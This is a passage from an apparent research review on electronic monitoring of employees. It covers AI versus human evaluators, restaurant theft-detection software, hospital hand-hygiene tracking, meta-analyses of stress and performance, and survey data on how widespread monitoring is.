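Almog and colleagues studied how the kind of evaluator changes the work. In November 2024 they hired 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. They told some people that ChatGPT would judge whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate, and told the others that a human would. Every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

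People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94. Among captions of the same length, theirs were graded 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, whether by PhD students or by an AI model. This suggests that they put less care into each sentence. Their average caption was not necessarily worse, though, because the extra length could make up for the weaker writing if graders reward length.

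They were also more likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text. The rate rose by 9.7 percentage points, from roughly 10 percent to 20 percent. Captions written with outside help tended to be better than the others, so the pasting does not explain the lower quality.

Employers may switch to AI evaluation anyway because it is much cheaper. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the script. Grading by three graduate students cost $6,480 and took them an average of 54 hours each. A manager who saw the lower cost and longer captions on the dashboard would probably think the change had gone well.

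### Giving a reason

Schlund and Zitek's fourth study tested whether the purpose of monitoring changes how people react to it. They asked 814 adults to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and that its purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. They then rated their autonomy and their intention to quit from 1 to 7:

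| Purpose and source | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development, algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development, person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. When the purpose was development, neither difference was statistically significant. The purpose mattered more than the source. Switching the algorithm from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69, nearly twice the 0.36 gap between the algorithm and the person when both were evaluating.

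This helps explain an apparent conflict with Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who proposed that people mind tracking less when they believe no human is looking. According to Schlund and Zitek, Raveendhran and Fast found that people felt more autonomous when an algorithm gave the feedback than when a human did, but in settings meant more to help people develop than to evaluate them. People may be glad to avoid a human's judgement when nothing else is at stake, but may want someone who can take their circumstances into account once their pay or job depends on the result.

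A vignette study measures what people expect to feel. Unlike employees, the participants had no reason to doubt the stated purpose of the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek warn that employers may face a strong backlash if they say monitoring is for development and then use it for evaluation.

Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested the effect of an explanation on paid work. They hired 434 freelancers on Upwork for a data-entry job. At first everyone worked under software that sent a screenshot and a summary of activity every ten minutes. The researchers then divided the workers into high and low performers and randomly assigned each half to three groups:

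| Workers | Monitoring stays | Monitoring ends |
|---|---|---|
| Low performers | One group hears that it stays because of their poor results; another gets no reason | One group |
| High performers | One group | One group hears that it ends because of their good results; another gets no reason |

On average, monitoring had no significant effect on performance, but failing to explain decisions about it did. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that low performers who had to keep the software without being given a reason produced about 17 percent less than those who could turn it off. High performers who lost the monitoring without being given a reason also produced 17 percent less than those who kept it.

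Neither main theory explains both results. If workers behaved well only because they feared detection, ending the monitoring should have reduced output whether or not the manager gave a reason. If monitoring mattered only as a sign of distrust, ending it should never have reduced output. Lyons concludes that workers want to understand their manager's decisions. High performers may also have taken the unexplained change to mean that nobody cared about their work anymore, though the experiment did not test this.

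The high performers' job satisfaction did not rise when monitoring ended, and they said they would rather have more pay. Everyone in the experiment began under the software, so it compares keeping the software with removing it. People who have never had it may react differently when an employer introduces it.

Monitoring can also improve performance when workers notice it more. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya. Performance improved when the monitors' activity was made more visible, with no change to the workers' contracts or the monitoring technology. Workers may have previously assumed that nobody looked at their records, which would be reasonable if one manager had thousands of screenshots to review.

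In another field experiment, a company used AI to track employees' behaviour, evaluate their performance and recommend improvements. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* separates the effect of better feedback from the effect of disclosing its source. The AI's feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from an AI lowered productivity. An employer interested only in output would therefore have a reason to hide the source, but employees can't properly question an evaluation if they don't know what produced it.

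### Knowledge that workers hold back

Employers can also use monitoring data to build replacements for the workers it describes. If software records how an experienced claims handler resolves difficult cases, her employer might use the records to train an AI system to do the same. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) used a large online survey experiment to test how full-time US workers respond to this possibility. Workers who learned of it were less willing to share their knowledge because they feared for their careers.

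Withholding help from colleagues as a form of resistance would be expensive for the employer, and activity scores would not detect it. A claims handler could type as much as before but stop explaining to colleagues why she rejected a claim. The result comes from a preliminary draft and from survey answers, which may overstate what people would do when a colleague asks for help.

Workers in the experiment favoured owning their data individually. Cullen and colleagues' model suggests that individual ownership would stop them from withholding knowledge but leave other workers worse off. If one claims handler sells her data, for example, the resulting system could also do her colleagues' jobs.

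### From a short task to a job

In their third study, Schlund and Zitek assigned the watcher at random and kept everything else the same, so they can say that the supposed AI caused the drop in ideas. They can't be as sure why, because they could only measure how much autonomy people felt, not assign it. Lower autonomy accounted for the extra criticism but not for the drop in ideas. They suggest that people might instead have had fewer ideas because they found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating.

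*The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation*, an experiment registered in 2025 for up to 1,500 participants, tests what people object to in AI monitoring by including an AI evaluator that applies human criteria. If people respond to it as they would to a person, they probably object to the standards that software usually applies. If they respond as they would to an ordinary AI evaluator, they object to being evaluated by software.

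A bigger difficulty is that the experiments were short. The students in Schlund and Zitek's second study worked for eight minutes, and the caption writers in Almog and colleagues' experiment worked for about 75. An office worker may have the same software on her laptop for three years. The experiments would overstate the harm if she stopped noticing the software after a month, and understate it if small irritations built up until she left. A 27 percent loss over five minutes therefore can't be used to estimate the loss over a year.

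Participants also had little to lose. The students received course credit or a $5 gift card, and the caption writers earned $14 on average. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, monitoring works because workers caught shirking lose a job worth keeping. Experiments without such a job may underestimate how much monitoring disciplines and frightens people. They may also overestimate how openly workers would criticize it, because a student who complains about a research assistant's AI doesn't risk losing her income.

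Over time, workers also learn which actions the software counts, managers change the targets, and people who hate the system leave for other jobs, so the remaining workforce minds it less. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* points out that one-off tasks leave out repeated cycles of evaluation and feedback. Such tasks also tend to be unfamiliar, so participants can't easily tell whether an evaluation is wrong. An accountant with 20 years' experience who gets a low score has better grounds to dispute it than a student scored on her first attempt at inventing a theme park.

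In *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of 41 sources, Lu (2026) considers experiments among the stronger evidence about cause but notes that they don't always capture the institutions around the software. A real workplace may have a union, an appeals process or a supervisor who ignores the dashboard. Each can change the consequences of a low score for the worker, and so how she responds to it.

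## What studies inside workplaces find

Studies inside workplaces can follow people in real jobs for months or years, but employers rarely pick at random which staff to monitor. So the best field studies use cases where chance, or a schedule set for other reasons, determined who was monitored and when.

### Theft in restaurants

One of the clearest gains comes from American restaurant chains. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) followed 392 restaurants in five chains as they installed Restaurant Guard, a program from the technology company NCR that searches sales records for signs that waiters are stealing. The most common trick it detects is called the wagon wheel. After a customer pays cash for a soda, the waiter uses the computer to move the soda to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, reprints the first bill without it, and keeps the money.

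Each week the program sent managers a report on suspected theft by each waiter. NCR had designed the program to flag only blatant cases, because falsely accusing an employee is costly, so the reported theft averaged just $108 a week per restaurant.

NCR told the researchers that installation dates depended on when its team was available, and the dates had little relation to a restaurant's earlier theft or revenue. Pierce and colleagues compared the change in each restaurant after installation with the change over the same weeks in restaurants still waiting for the program, so a holiday that raised sales everywhere would cancel out. NCR also ran the program on records from before installation, which let the researchers count thefts that managers had never seen.

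After installation, detected theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22 percent. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by 10.5 percent. Tips, which had averaged 14.8 percent of the bill, rose by 0.3 percentage points. To check that these results were not due to chance, the researchers gave each restaurant a false installation date and repeated the analysis 60 times for each outcome. At most two of the 60 runs produced a statistically significant effect, and those effects were much smaller than the real ones.

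Managers fired few of the waiters they now knew to be stealing. Training replacements is expensive, and many managers would have had to replace much of their staff. Most managers avoided confronting anyone, and either announced the new program or let word of it get around. The improvement came mainly from the same waiters stealing less and selling more. Waiters with a record of theft left more often than others, but seldom within two weeks of a report, so they probably quit because the job paid less without the stolen money.

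Pierce and colleagues explain the extra sales with Holmström and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks. When the program keeps a waiter from pocketing the price of a few sodas, he can make up the lost money by selling more desserts and earning larger tips. A salaried clerk whose employer blocks shopping sites has no similar reason to spend that time working.

This explanation probably accounts for only part of the extra revenue, which was about 125 times the fall in detected theft. Waiters sold $2.02 more per hour after installation. For a typical restaurant with 15.5 waiters, that comes to about $690 a week if each worked 22 hours, the average for all staff in the data. Some of the remainder may come from a fall in theft that the program could not detect. Waiters with no record of theft also worked 2.25 hours more a week, which may have contributed. The published version of *Cleaning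 House* considers other explanations, including a stronger sense of fairness and a belief among staff that managers were watching everything more closely.

### Hand washing and other clear rules

A waiter who moves a paid-for soda to another bill is breaking a rule that everyone in the restaurant understands, and call-centre workers who invent donations are also breaking a clear rule. Pierce and colleagues cite a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002), in which a higher risk of an audit led some call-centre workers to report fewer fabricated donations. Unlike the restaurant study, this was a true experiment, but it did not show what happened to the rest of the workers' output.

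Health workers follow hand-hygiene guidelines less than half the time on average, according to *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015). The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, as Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports. Compliance rose when hospitals began tracking individuals, then gradually declined. Three years into the programme it was back to its level in the first month, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018). A study lasting a few months would therefore have overstated the gain, though the gain was still substantial after three years. The researchers estimated that compliance would take ten years to fall to its level before tracking.

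Some hospital units stopped tracking individuals but continued to record the use of dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that hand-washing compliance in these units dropped below its level before the tracking began. If monitoring had only added a fear of being caught, ending it should have returned caregivers to their old habits. The drop fits Frey's theory of crowding out. A nurse who used to wash her hands for her patients' sake may come to do it because she is being tracked, and stop when the tracking ends.

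Staff may also have taken the end of tracking as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand washing. Kala and Lyons's high-performing freelancers, who produced less when their monitoring ended without explanation, may have drawn a similar conclusion. Either way, a hospital that starts tracking and later abandons it could leave patients worse off than if it had never started. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers in the hand-washing study wrote that electronic monitoring "is not a panacea" and has to fit with an organisation's norms, culture and leadership.

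Airline captains have discretion over fuel use, which depends on many decisions during a flight. In *The impact of management practices on employee productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) tested four practices with commercial captains: monitoring, performance feedback, targets, and incentives that benefited someone else. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) report in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, a statistical summary of research on monitoring, that the captains cut their fuel use most clearly when they had a specific target.

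Captains can improve their fuel figures only by using less fuel, whereas staff at the Chinese medical-device company could meet their quota of AI queries by sending the same question over and over. The airline also wants to save fuel for its own sake, while employers don't buy monitoring software to get more keystrokes.

### Effects on the rest of the job

Monitoring one part of a job can make workers do worse at another. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins, checked their work and penalised mistakes. The quality of the work improved only when the penalties were harsh. The researchers also recorded punctuality, without rewarding or punishing it, and found that it fell substantially under monitoring, whatever the penalty. About 10 percent of the students stole coins, and monitoring did not change that share.

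An employer who looked only at the error rate would conclude that harsh monitoring worked. The students who came late may have been taking revenge, or they may have concluded that the employer cared only about accuracy. In the restaurants, by contrast, workers already earned tips for the tasks the software ignored. Together, the two studies suggest that an employer should check what workers gain from unmonitored tasks before deciding how closely to monitor the rest.

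Call centres are a harder case because a good call requires judgement as well as speed. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave reports two field studies. In the first, which followed employees over time, call quality was higher when assessments were closer together. The second, at two call centres, matched data from supervisors and employees with the monitoring system's records. Employees did their tasks better, and did more to help beyond their formal duties, if their supervisors used the system more often. How often supervisors used it was not significantly linked to counterproductive behaviour.

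These are associations, so they do not show that more frequent checks improved the calls. A conscientious supervisor might use the system often, coach people well and resolve their complaints, and the coaching might be what improved the calls. But the results do not fit well with the idea that frequent monitoring always makes employees resentful. They also concern monitoring that a supervisor uses, whereas office software often collects data that nobody looks at until something goes wrong.

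### What separates the cases

The most convincing gains come from monitoring work that has a clear rule and a record of whether someone followed it. For example, a soda that appears on two bills is good evidence of theft. But an analyst who hasn't typed for forty minutes may well be working, and the only change that telling her about the gap suggests is to type more.

Whether monitoring worked depended less clearly on penalties. Theft fell even though most restaurant managers punished nobody, while the students identified coins more accurately only when mistakes carried a large penalty. This may be because a thief can simply stop stealing, whereas identifying coins more accurately takes sustained concentration. If so, penalties would matter less for enforcing a rule than for raising effort. But the two jobs also differed in pay, length and many other ways, and the studies did not test this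 explanation.

Feedback is useful when it contains something the worker did not know. A captain may not know how much fuel a particular choice wastes, and a call-centre worker may not notice that she interrupts customers. But an activity rate of 43 percent gives a programmer little to act on. In Kala and Lyons's data-entry experiment, the closest test of office-style software, monitoring made no significant difference on average, even though such repetitive work suits monitoring better than most office jobs do.

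### The pooled results

A single study can be misleading because its workplace is unusual or because a small sample produces a large effect by chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Siegel and colleagues combined 233 results from 70 separate samples, using experiments, comparisons of monitored and unmonitored groups, and surveys that asked workers how much they were monitored.

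| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Pairs out of 100 in which the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55 |

The last column converts each correlation into the number of pairs, out of 100, in which a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one. If monitoring made no difference, the number would be 50. A correlation of 0.11 raises it to 56, assuming equally large groups and scores that follow a bell curve. Many monitored workers are therefore less stressed than many unmonitored ones, and nobody could tell from a person's stress alone whether her employer was monitoring her.

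Small average differences in stress can still matter at the extremes. If, for example, the most stressed 10 percent of unmonitored workers have trouble sleeping, then with the same correlation, about 14 percent of monitored workers would be at least that stressed. In a company with 10,000 employees, roughly 400 more people would have trouble sleeping if monitoring causes the difference.

Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects probably become severe over time, because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. This is plausible, but a correlation measured once cannot show it. Testing it would require studies that follow the same workers over several years.

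The result for counterproductive behaviour can be consistent with the fall in theft at the restaurants, because the two measure different things. Pierce and colleagues counted only the kinds of theft that the software was designed to detect. The studies in the meta-analysis used reports from workers or their colleagues, and covered behaviour such as loafing online and mistreating co-workers. A waiter might stop stealing sodas but become ruder to his manager. Ten of the 11 samples came from workplaces, where employers may have introduced monitoring because workers were already misbehaving. Thiel's experiment on cheating is therefore better evidence that monitoring can lead to rule-breaking.

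Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand hygiene, on the grounds that hand washing is a single, well-defined act while most work has many parts. This was reasonable for a summary of ordinary jobs, but it excluded one of the kinds of monitoring with the best evidence of a benefit. The near-zero average effect on performance therefore does not mean that monitoring never works.

### What an average of zero can hide

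The average correlation between monitoring and performance is close to zero and its interval is narrow, but an employer can't infer from this that monitoring will do nothing to output in her own company. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true correlations follow a bell curve around −0.01, about one in seven is above 0.10 and nearly one in five is below −0.10. Monitoring would then noticeably help some employers and noticeably hurt a slightly larger number.

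The correlation between monitoring and stress varied even more, with a standard deviation of 0.18. It is positive on average, but by the same arithmetic, about a quarter of settings would show less stress under monitoring. Perhaps some of those workers had feared that their boss would judge them unfairly, and found a record reassuring.

Kalischko and Riedl counted results across studies and found the same disagreement. Of 20 results on performance, nine were positive, four were negative and seven showed no effect. Of 20 results on stress, 13 were unfavourable and two were favourable. Counting gives a study of 30 students as much weight as one of 3,000 employees and ignores the size of the effects. This helps explain how their count could lean towards gains in performance while the weighted average was zero.

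In seven of the studies they reviewed, monitoring helped performance less, or harmed it more, when the task was difficult. Someone copying addresses into a form may speed up when she knows her manager can see the total, but someone looking for the cause of a software fault may be distracted by the thought of being watched.

The pooled data do not show that monitoring raises the amount of work while lowering its quality, a trade-off that would fit the theory of jobs with several tasks. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both quantity and quality. If opposing effects do cancel out, they must do so between workplaces, or in parts of the job that the studies did not measure, such as the punctuality of the students who sorted coins.

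### Targets and feedback

Monitoring appears to do more harm when workers have performance targets. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 in studies with targets and −0.08 in studies without them. However, targets did not clearly raise stress, and the results for targets came from only two samples, which together measured satisfaction in 120 people.

The results for feedback look worse still:

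| Outcome | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 (2 samples) | −0.10 (5 samples) |
| Stress | 0.27 (4 samples) | −0.02 (11 samples) |
| Performance | 0.05 (6 samples) | −0.02 (21 samples) |

Feedback is supposed to be the main advantage of developmental monitoring, so it would be odd if telling people how they are doing upset them this much. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have been useless, such as a running count of work already done. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that, for satisfaction and stress, every sample without feedback came from a laboratory, and all but one of the samples with feedback came from a workplace. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of feedback from the difference between a short task and a real job, and it does not give employers a good reason to hide the data from their staff.

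### Laboratory and field

Comparing laboratory with field studies directly gives a similar pattern for stress:

| Outcome | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (5 samples) | −0.13 (11 samples) |
| Stress | 0.00 (13 samples) | 0.16 (21 samples) |
| Performance | −0.03 (24 samples) | 0.04 (8 samples) |

The differences between laboratory and workplace studies for satisfaction and performance are small enough to be due to chance. For stress, Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the problem. That seems plausible for some of the experiments: in one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes.

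The field studies could also overestimate how much stress monitoring causes. Simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor, and they tend to give workers little control and may be stressful anyway. If a survey finds more stress among heavily monitored call-centre staff than among lightly monitored accountants, the difference may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same complaint about the evidence in 1987.

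Field experiments could settle how much stress monitoring causes, because they randomly assign workers in real jobs. Siegel and colleagues found only three among the studies they pooled, including the one with airline captains. The laboratory average of zero is therefore weak evidence that monitoring is harmless, and the field average of 0.16 is an uncertain estimate of its effect on stress.

### Purpose, intrusion and openness

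How an employer monitors workers may matter more than whether it does. An early draft of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. It compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones, and also compared workers whose monitoring differed in how intrusive or open it was.

The draft found a small gain in task performance, with a correlation of 0.11. The team later enlarged the analysis to 94 samples and 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. In the draft, the gain came from monitoring aimed at the person, such as video or location tracking, where the correlation was 0.19. For monitoring aimed at the task, such as measuring typing speed, the correlation was 0.01 across 16 samples. Task monitoring, the category closest to keystroke counting, was still associated with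 more stress, with a correlation of 0.17.

The draft also compared the reasons employers gave:

| Stated purpose | Task performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Safety or administration | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.05 | 0.19 |

Ravid and colleagues conclude that employers who monitor without an explicit purpose should not expect better performance. The advice is sensible, but the intervals around their figures overlap. Siegel and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. The correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.03 when participants were given no purpose and −0.04 when they were told the purpose was to maintain performance. The pooled evidence therefore does not settle whether giving a reason helps. Kala and Lyons's randomised experiment is better evidence.

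The data also don't fully support the claim that monitoring causes stress whatever its form. None of the studies of developmental monitoring in the draft measured stress. There were only four samples for safety and administrative monitoring, and the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.37, so the true correlation could be zero. A fairer summary is that stress was higher under every kind of monitoring for which researchers had measured it, but they had not measured it for developmental monitoring, the kind most likely to be an exception.

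The evidence on attitudes is stronger. More intrusive monitoring, which collects more kinds of data, singles out individuals or gives them less control, was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22) and fairness (−0.16). Performance was also worse (−0.22), though this figure comes from six samples and its interval almost reaches zero. When workers had some control over how and when they were monitored, they thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26) and felt it invaded their privacy less (−0.15).

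Openness about monitoring had some of the largest correlations in the draft. Workers whose employers told them more about the monitoring were more satisfied (0.38), more committed to the organisation (0.29) and more likely to feel that it supported them (0.37). The correlation with performance was 0.10, which could be due to chance, but there was no sign that openness made people work less. An employer can be more open without buying anything, for example by showing staff the list of applications the software labels unproductive.

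These correlations may partly reflect other differences between employers, since a company that explains its monitoring may also pay on time and listen to complaints. Only two samples measured both openness and stress, too few for the researchers to analyse, so Insightful's suggestion that hidden monitoring would spare workers stress remains untested here.

### Why earlier analyses found gains

Before they began, Siegel and colleagues registered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance. They based it on agency theory and on Backhaus (2019), the most recent earlier meta-analysis, which had found a positive relationship. Their finding is more believable because it contradicts their prediction, so they had no obvious reason to prefer it.

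They do not fully explain the disagreement, but their methods may account for part of it. Another meta-analysis, Carroll (2008), covered only cases in which monitoring came with feedback. Workers who are told they keep making the same mistake may improve because of that feedback, so an average of such studies cannot show what monitoring would do without it. In Siegel and colleagues' data, performance was slightly better with feedback than without it, though neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

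They also searched more widely, adding economics and computer science databases to those in business psychology. Among the less precise results, more pointed to gains in performance than to losses, so an analysis with fewer precise studies to outweigh them could have found a positive average effect. They found no sign in statistical tests that small studies had biased the new averages.

Even the wider search found few studies of what happens to supervisors, who may also lose autonomy. In one study that Siegel and colleagues describe, managers complained that they had to meet performance indicators even when doing so had bad side effects. A supervisor in that position might tell an employee to end a difficult call early, although both know the customer will ring back.

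### The software missing from the averages

Most of this research is about older technology. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues included are from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. Most took place in call centres or laboratories. Ravid and colleagues finished their search for the draft in December 2019, just before the pandemic. They note that few studies had considered where people worked, though monitoring that seems normal in an office may feel intrusive in a bedroom.

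Neither meta-analysis has a separate category for software that turns keystrokes, applications and screenshots into a productivity score. A call centre that timed calls in 1995 and a company that ranks remote staff by activity in 2022 could both count as monitoring, so an employer cannot use the averages to predict what a product such as Teramind or WorkSmart will do. Vendors who promise large gains still bear the burden of proof, because decades of research on simpler jobs, where output is easier to measure, found no gain on average.

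Modern products could have larger effects than older systems, for better or worse. They record more than a call timer did, which makes them more intrusive, and more intrusive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes. They could also provide better feedback if they gave workers useful information about their work. Old and new systems are also hard to compare because there is no validated measure of how much monitoring a person is under. Many researchers invent their own, so "heavy monitoring" may mean a daily report in one study and a live view of the screen in another.

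Lu warns that findings from warehouses, where software may improve speed and reliability in the short term, may not apply to creative or professional work. He also distinguishes short-term output from whether people can sustain it. A picker who handles more parcels this month may be exhausted by next year. If she quits, a study that counts only parcels per hour will still have recorded her higher output as a success.

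Employers also rarely introduce monitoring by itself. They may add bonuses, set new targets or divide jobs into simpler steps at the same time, and Siegel and colleagues found no research on which of these changes usually accompany the software. If a company installs a tracker in the same month it starts paying staff by results, comparing output before and after can't separate the tracker's effect from that of the new pay.

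## What surveys of workers and managers report

Surveys are the main way to estimate how many people work under monitoring, because employers often don't have to disclose it. They also cover many jobs that researchers have never studied up close. But they cannot isolate the effect of monitoring any better than a before-and-after comparison can.

Good US figures are recent. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng pointed out in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) that the Census Bureau left out monitoring when it began asking companies about advanced technology in 2018. They had to use sources such as the early results of a survey of 10,000 retail and food-service workers, whom other researchers had recruited through Facebook advertisements. In that survey, 80 percent said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. Workers who answer an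 advertisement may differ from those who don't, and two industries don't represent the whole economy.

### How common monitoring is

Several surveys have since used broader samples. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 US workers through the polling company YouGov for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. The American Job Quality Survey covered 18,429 US adults who had worked for pay in the past week. Its results appear in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

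The largest survey consisted of 70,316 telephone interviews across all 27 EU countries, with people whose mobile numbers were chosen at random. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Eurofound's *A new world of work* gives figures from another survey of European workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the answers of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries.

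| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers | Any electronic monitoring, including cameras | 68% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers | Productivity monitoring | 37% |
| American Job Quality Survey | US employees | Technology that monitors work performance, even "a little" | 42% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Digital tracking of hours worked | 37% |
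| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Monitoring of keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% |
| Eurofound | European workers | A computer program that monitors performance to a large or some extent | 17% |
| OECD | Managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | At least one monitoring tool in the firm | 67% |
| OECD | US managers | At least one monitoring tool in the firm | 90% |

The 11 percent figure for computer monitoring is the closest match to what products such as Teramind and Hubstaff do. It ranges from 4 percent in Hungary to 20 percent in Malta and Luxembourg. Central and Eastern Europe has the most monitoring overall, partly because cameras are common there (about half of workers in Romania and Bulgaria report them). The pattern for computer monitoring is different. The Netherlands has one of the lowest levels of monitoring in general, yet 14 percent of Dutch workers say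 their employer tracks their computer use, compared with 10 percent in Poland.

In Britain, the Chartered Management Institute polled more than 900 managers in 2025. According to Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025), nearly a third said their organisation monitored employees' online activity. The most common methods were tracking login and logout times (39 percent), checking browser history (36 percent) and checking email content (35 percent). Screen recording was less common (14 percent).

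### Why the figures differ

Managers tend to report more monitoring than workers do, partly because they are answering about the whole company. If a firm with 1,000 employees tracks the vans of its 50 drivers, every manager there can truthfully say that the firm monitors workers, but only 5 percent of the workforce can say they are monitored. The OECD also defined monitoring broadly, counting a firm as an adopter if it used even one tool, such as software that records working time or checks whether someone has finished a task. The OECD says this broad definition explains its high overall figures.

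Percentages of managers can also become percentages of companies in retelling. ITPro reported the British poll as showing that a third of companies use bossware on staff at home, but the institute had polled managers, and one big company can employ many of them. Similarly, The New York Times found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked productivity, but Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 report gives this as "8 in 10 of the largest private-sector businesses", which sounds like a rate for big companies in general. His 2026 report on union members gives the finding correctly.

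The results also depend heavily on what counts as monitoring and which workers are asked. The 42 percent in the American Job Quality Survey falls to 26 percent without the workers who reported only "a little" monitoring. Hertel-Fernandez found that 52 percent of workers who regularly use a computer, phone or tablet at work had their devices monitored. Those users make up 83 percent of workers, so this is about 43 percent of all workers, slightly fewer than the 45 percent who reported cameras.

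The hardest problem is that workers can only report monitoring they know about. In the American Job Quality Survey, 42 percent said their employer monitored their performance and 17 percent were unsure. If all of the unsure workers were monitored, the total would be 59 percent. In the EU, only about half of respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. Managers may not know either. In the British poll, the share who said they had no idea what tracking their employer did was nearly as large as the share who said it tracked people. Workers can also assume they are being monitored when they are not.

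Comparing countries through worker surveys is risky because workers can report only the monitoring they know about. Workers in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland report a lot of monitoring, and more than 60 percent say their employer told them about it. Both figures are lower in Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands. Employers who monitor more may feel more obliged to tell workers, but Austrian workers may also not know how much monitoring there is. Comparisons between the US and Europe are a little safer in the OECD survey, which asked managers in each country the same questions, though it counts the firms that have the tools and not the workers they monitor.

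### Whom employers monitor most

Hertel-Fernandez found large gaps between some groups of US workers:

| Group | Reported any electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| White workers | 65% |
| Hispanic workers | 73% |
| Black workers | 82% |
| Non-union workers | 64% |
| Union workers | 85% |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 workers | 43% |
| Organisations with 1,000 or more | 88% |

He attributes the racial gap to the kinds of work people do, since Black and Hispanic workers are more often in occupations and industries with heavy monitoring. If about an eighth of the respondents were Black, the 82 percent comes from roughly 160 people and could easily be off by six points, but the gap with white workers is too wide for that error to explain. Black workers were also more likely to say that software set their schedules (52 percent, compared with 30 percent of white workers).

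Union members may report more monitoring than other workers because they know more about it. In Hertel-Fernandez's follow-up survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025, 23 percent said their contract required the employer to notify workers before introducing new tracking tools. Such clauses could explain the whole 21-point gap only if nearly all of those members would otherwise have been unaware of the monitoring. Unions may also inform workers in other ways, but firm size probably matters too, since unions tend to be in large organisations, which monitor more. In the EU, the correlation between having a union in the workplace and the amount of monitoring is only 0.04.

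Surveys from the two continents seem to differ on how monitoring varies with pay. Hertel-Fernandez found similar levels of monitoring at every level of earnings and education. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that low-paid workers were more likely to be monitored physically, through cameras, sensors and vehicle tracking (a correlation with income of −0.14). The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.03, for what they call activity monitoring, which covers computers, calls, email, internet use and social media. Both results could be right. If employers track low-paid workers through cameras and vehicles and better-paid workers through their computers, a question about "any monitoring" will show little difference between them. Hertel-Fernandez also notes that the form of surveillance varies between groups even where the total doesn't.

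The kind of monitoring differs sharply between some occupations. In the EU survey, 60 percent of heavy truck drivers said their employer tracked their vehicle, but only 10 percent reported monitoring of their computer use. Among bank tellers, 28 percent reported computer monitoring, though this figure is based on just 131 interviews. Because most truck drivers are men and most clerks are women, men and women probably face different kinds of monitoring, whatever their overall rates.

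In the EU, people who work from home are somewhat more likely to be under activity monitoring (0.10) and less likely to be under physical monitoring (−0.13). Their overall level of monitoring is about average. British managers were more likely to say that their organisation monitored on-site staff (36 percent) than hybrid staff (32 percent) or remote staff (30 percent).

### Pace, injury and stress

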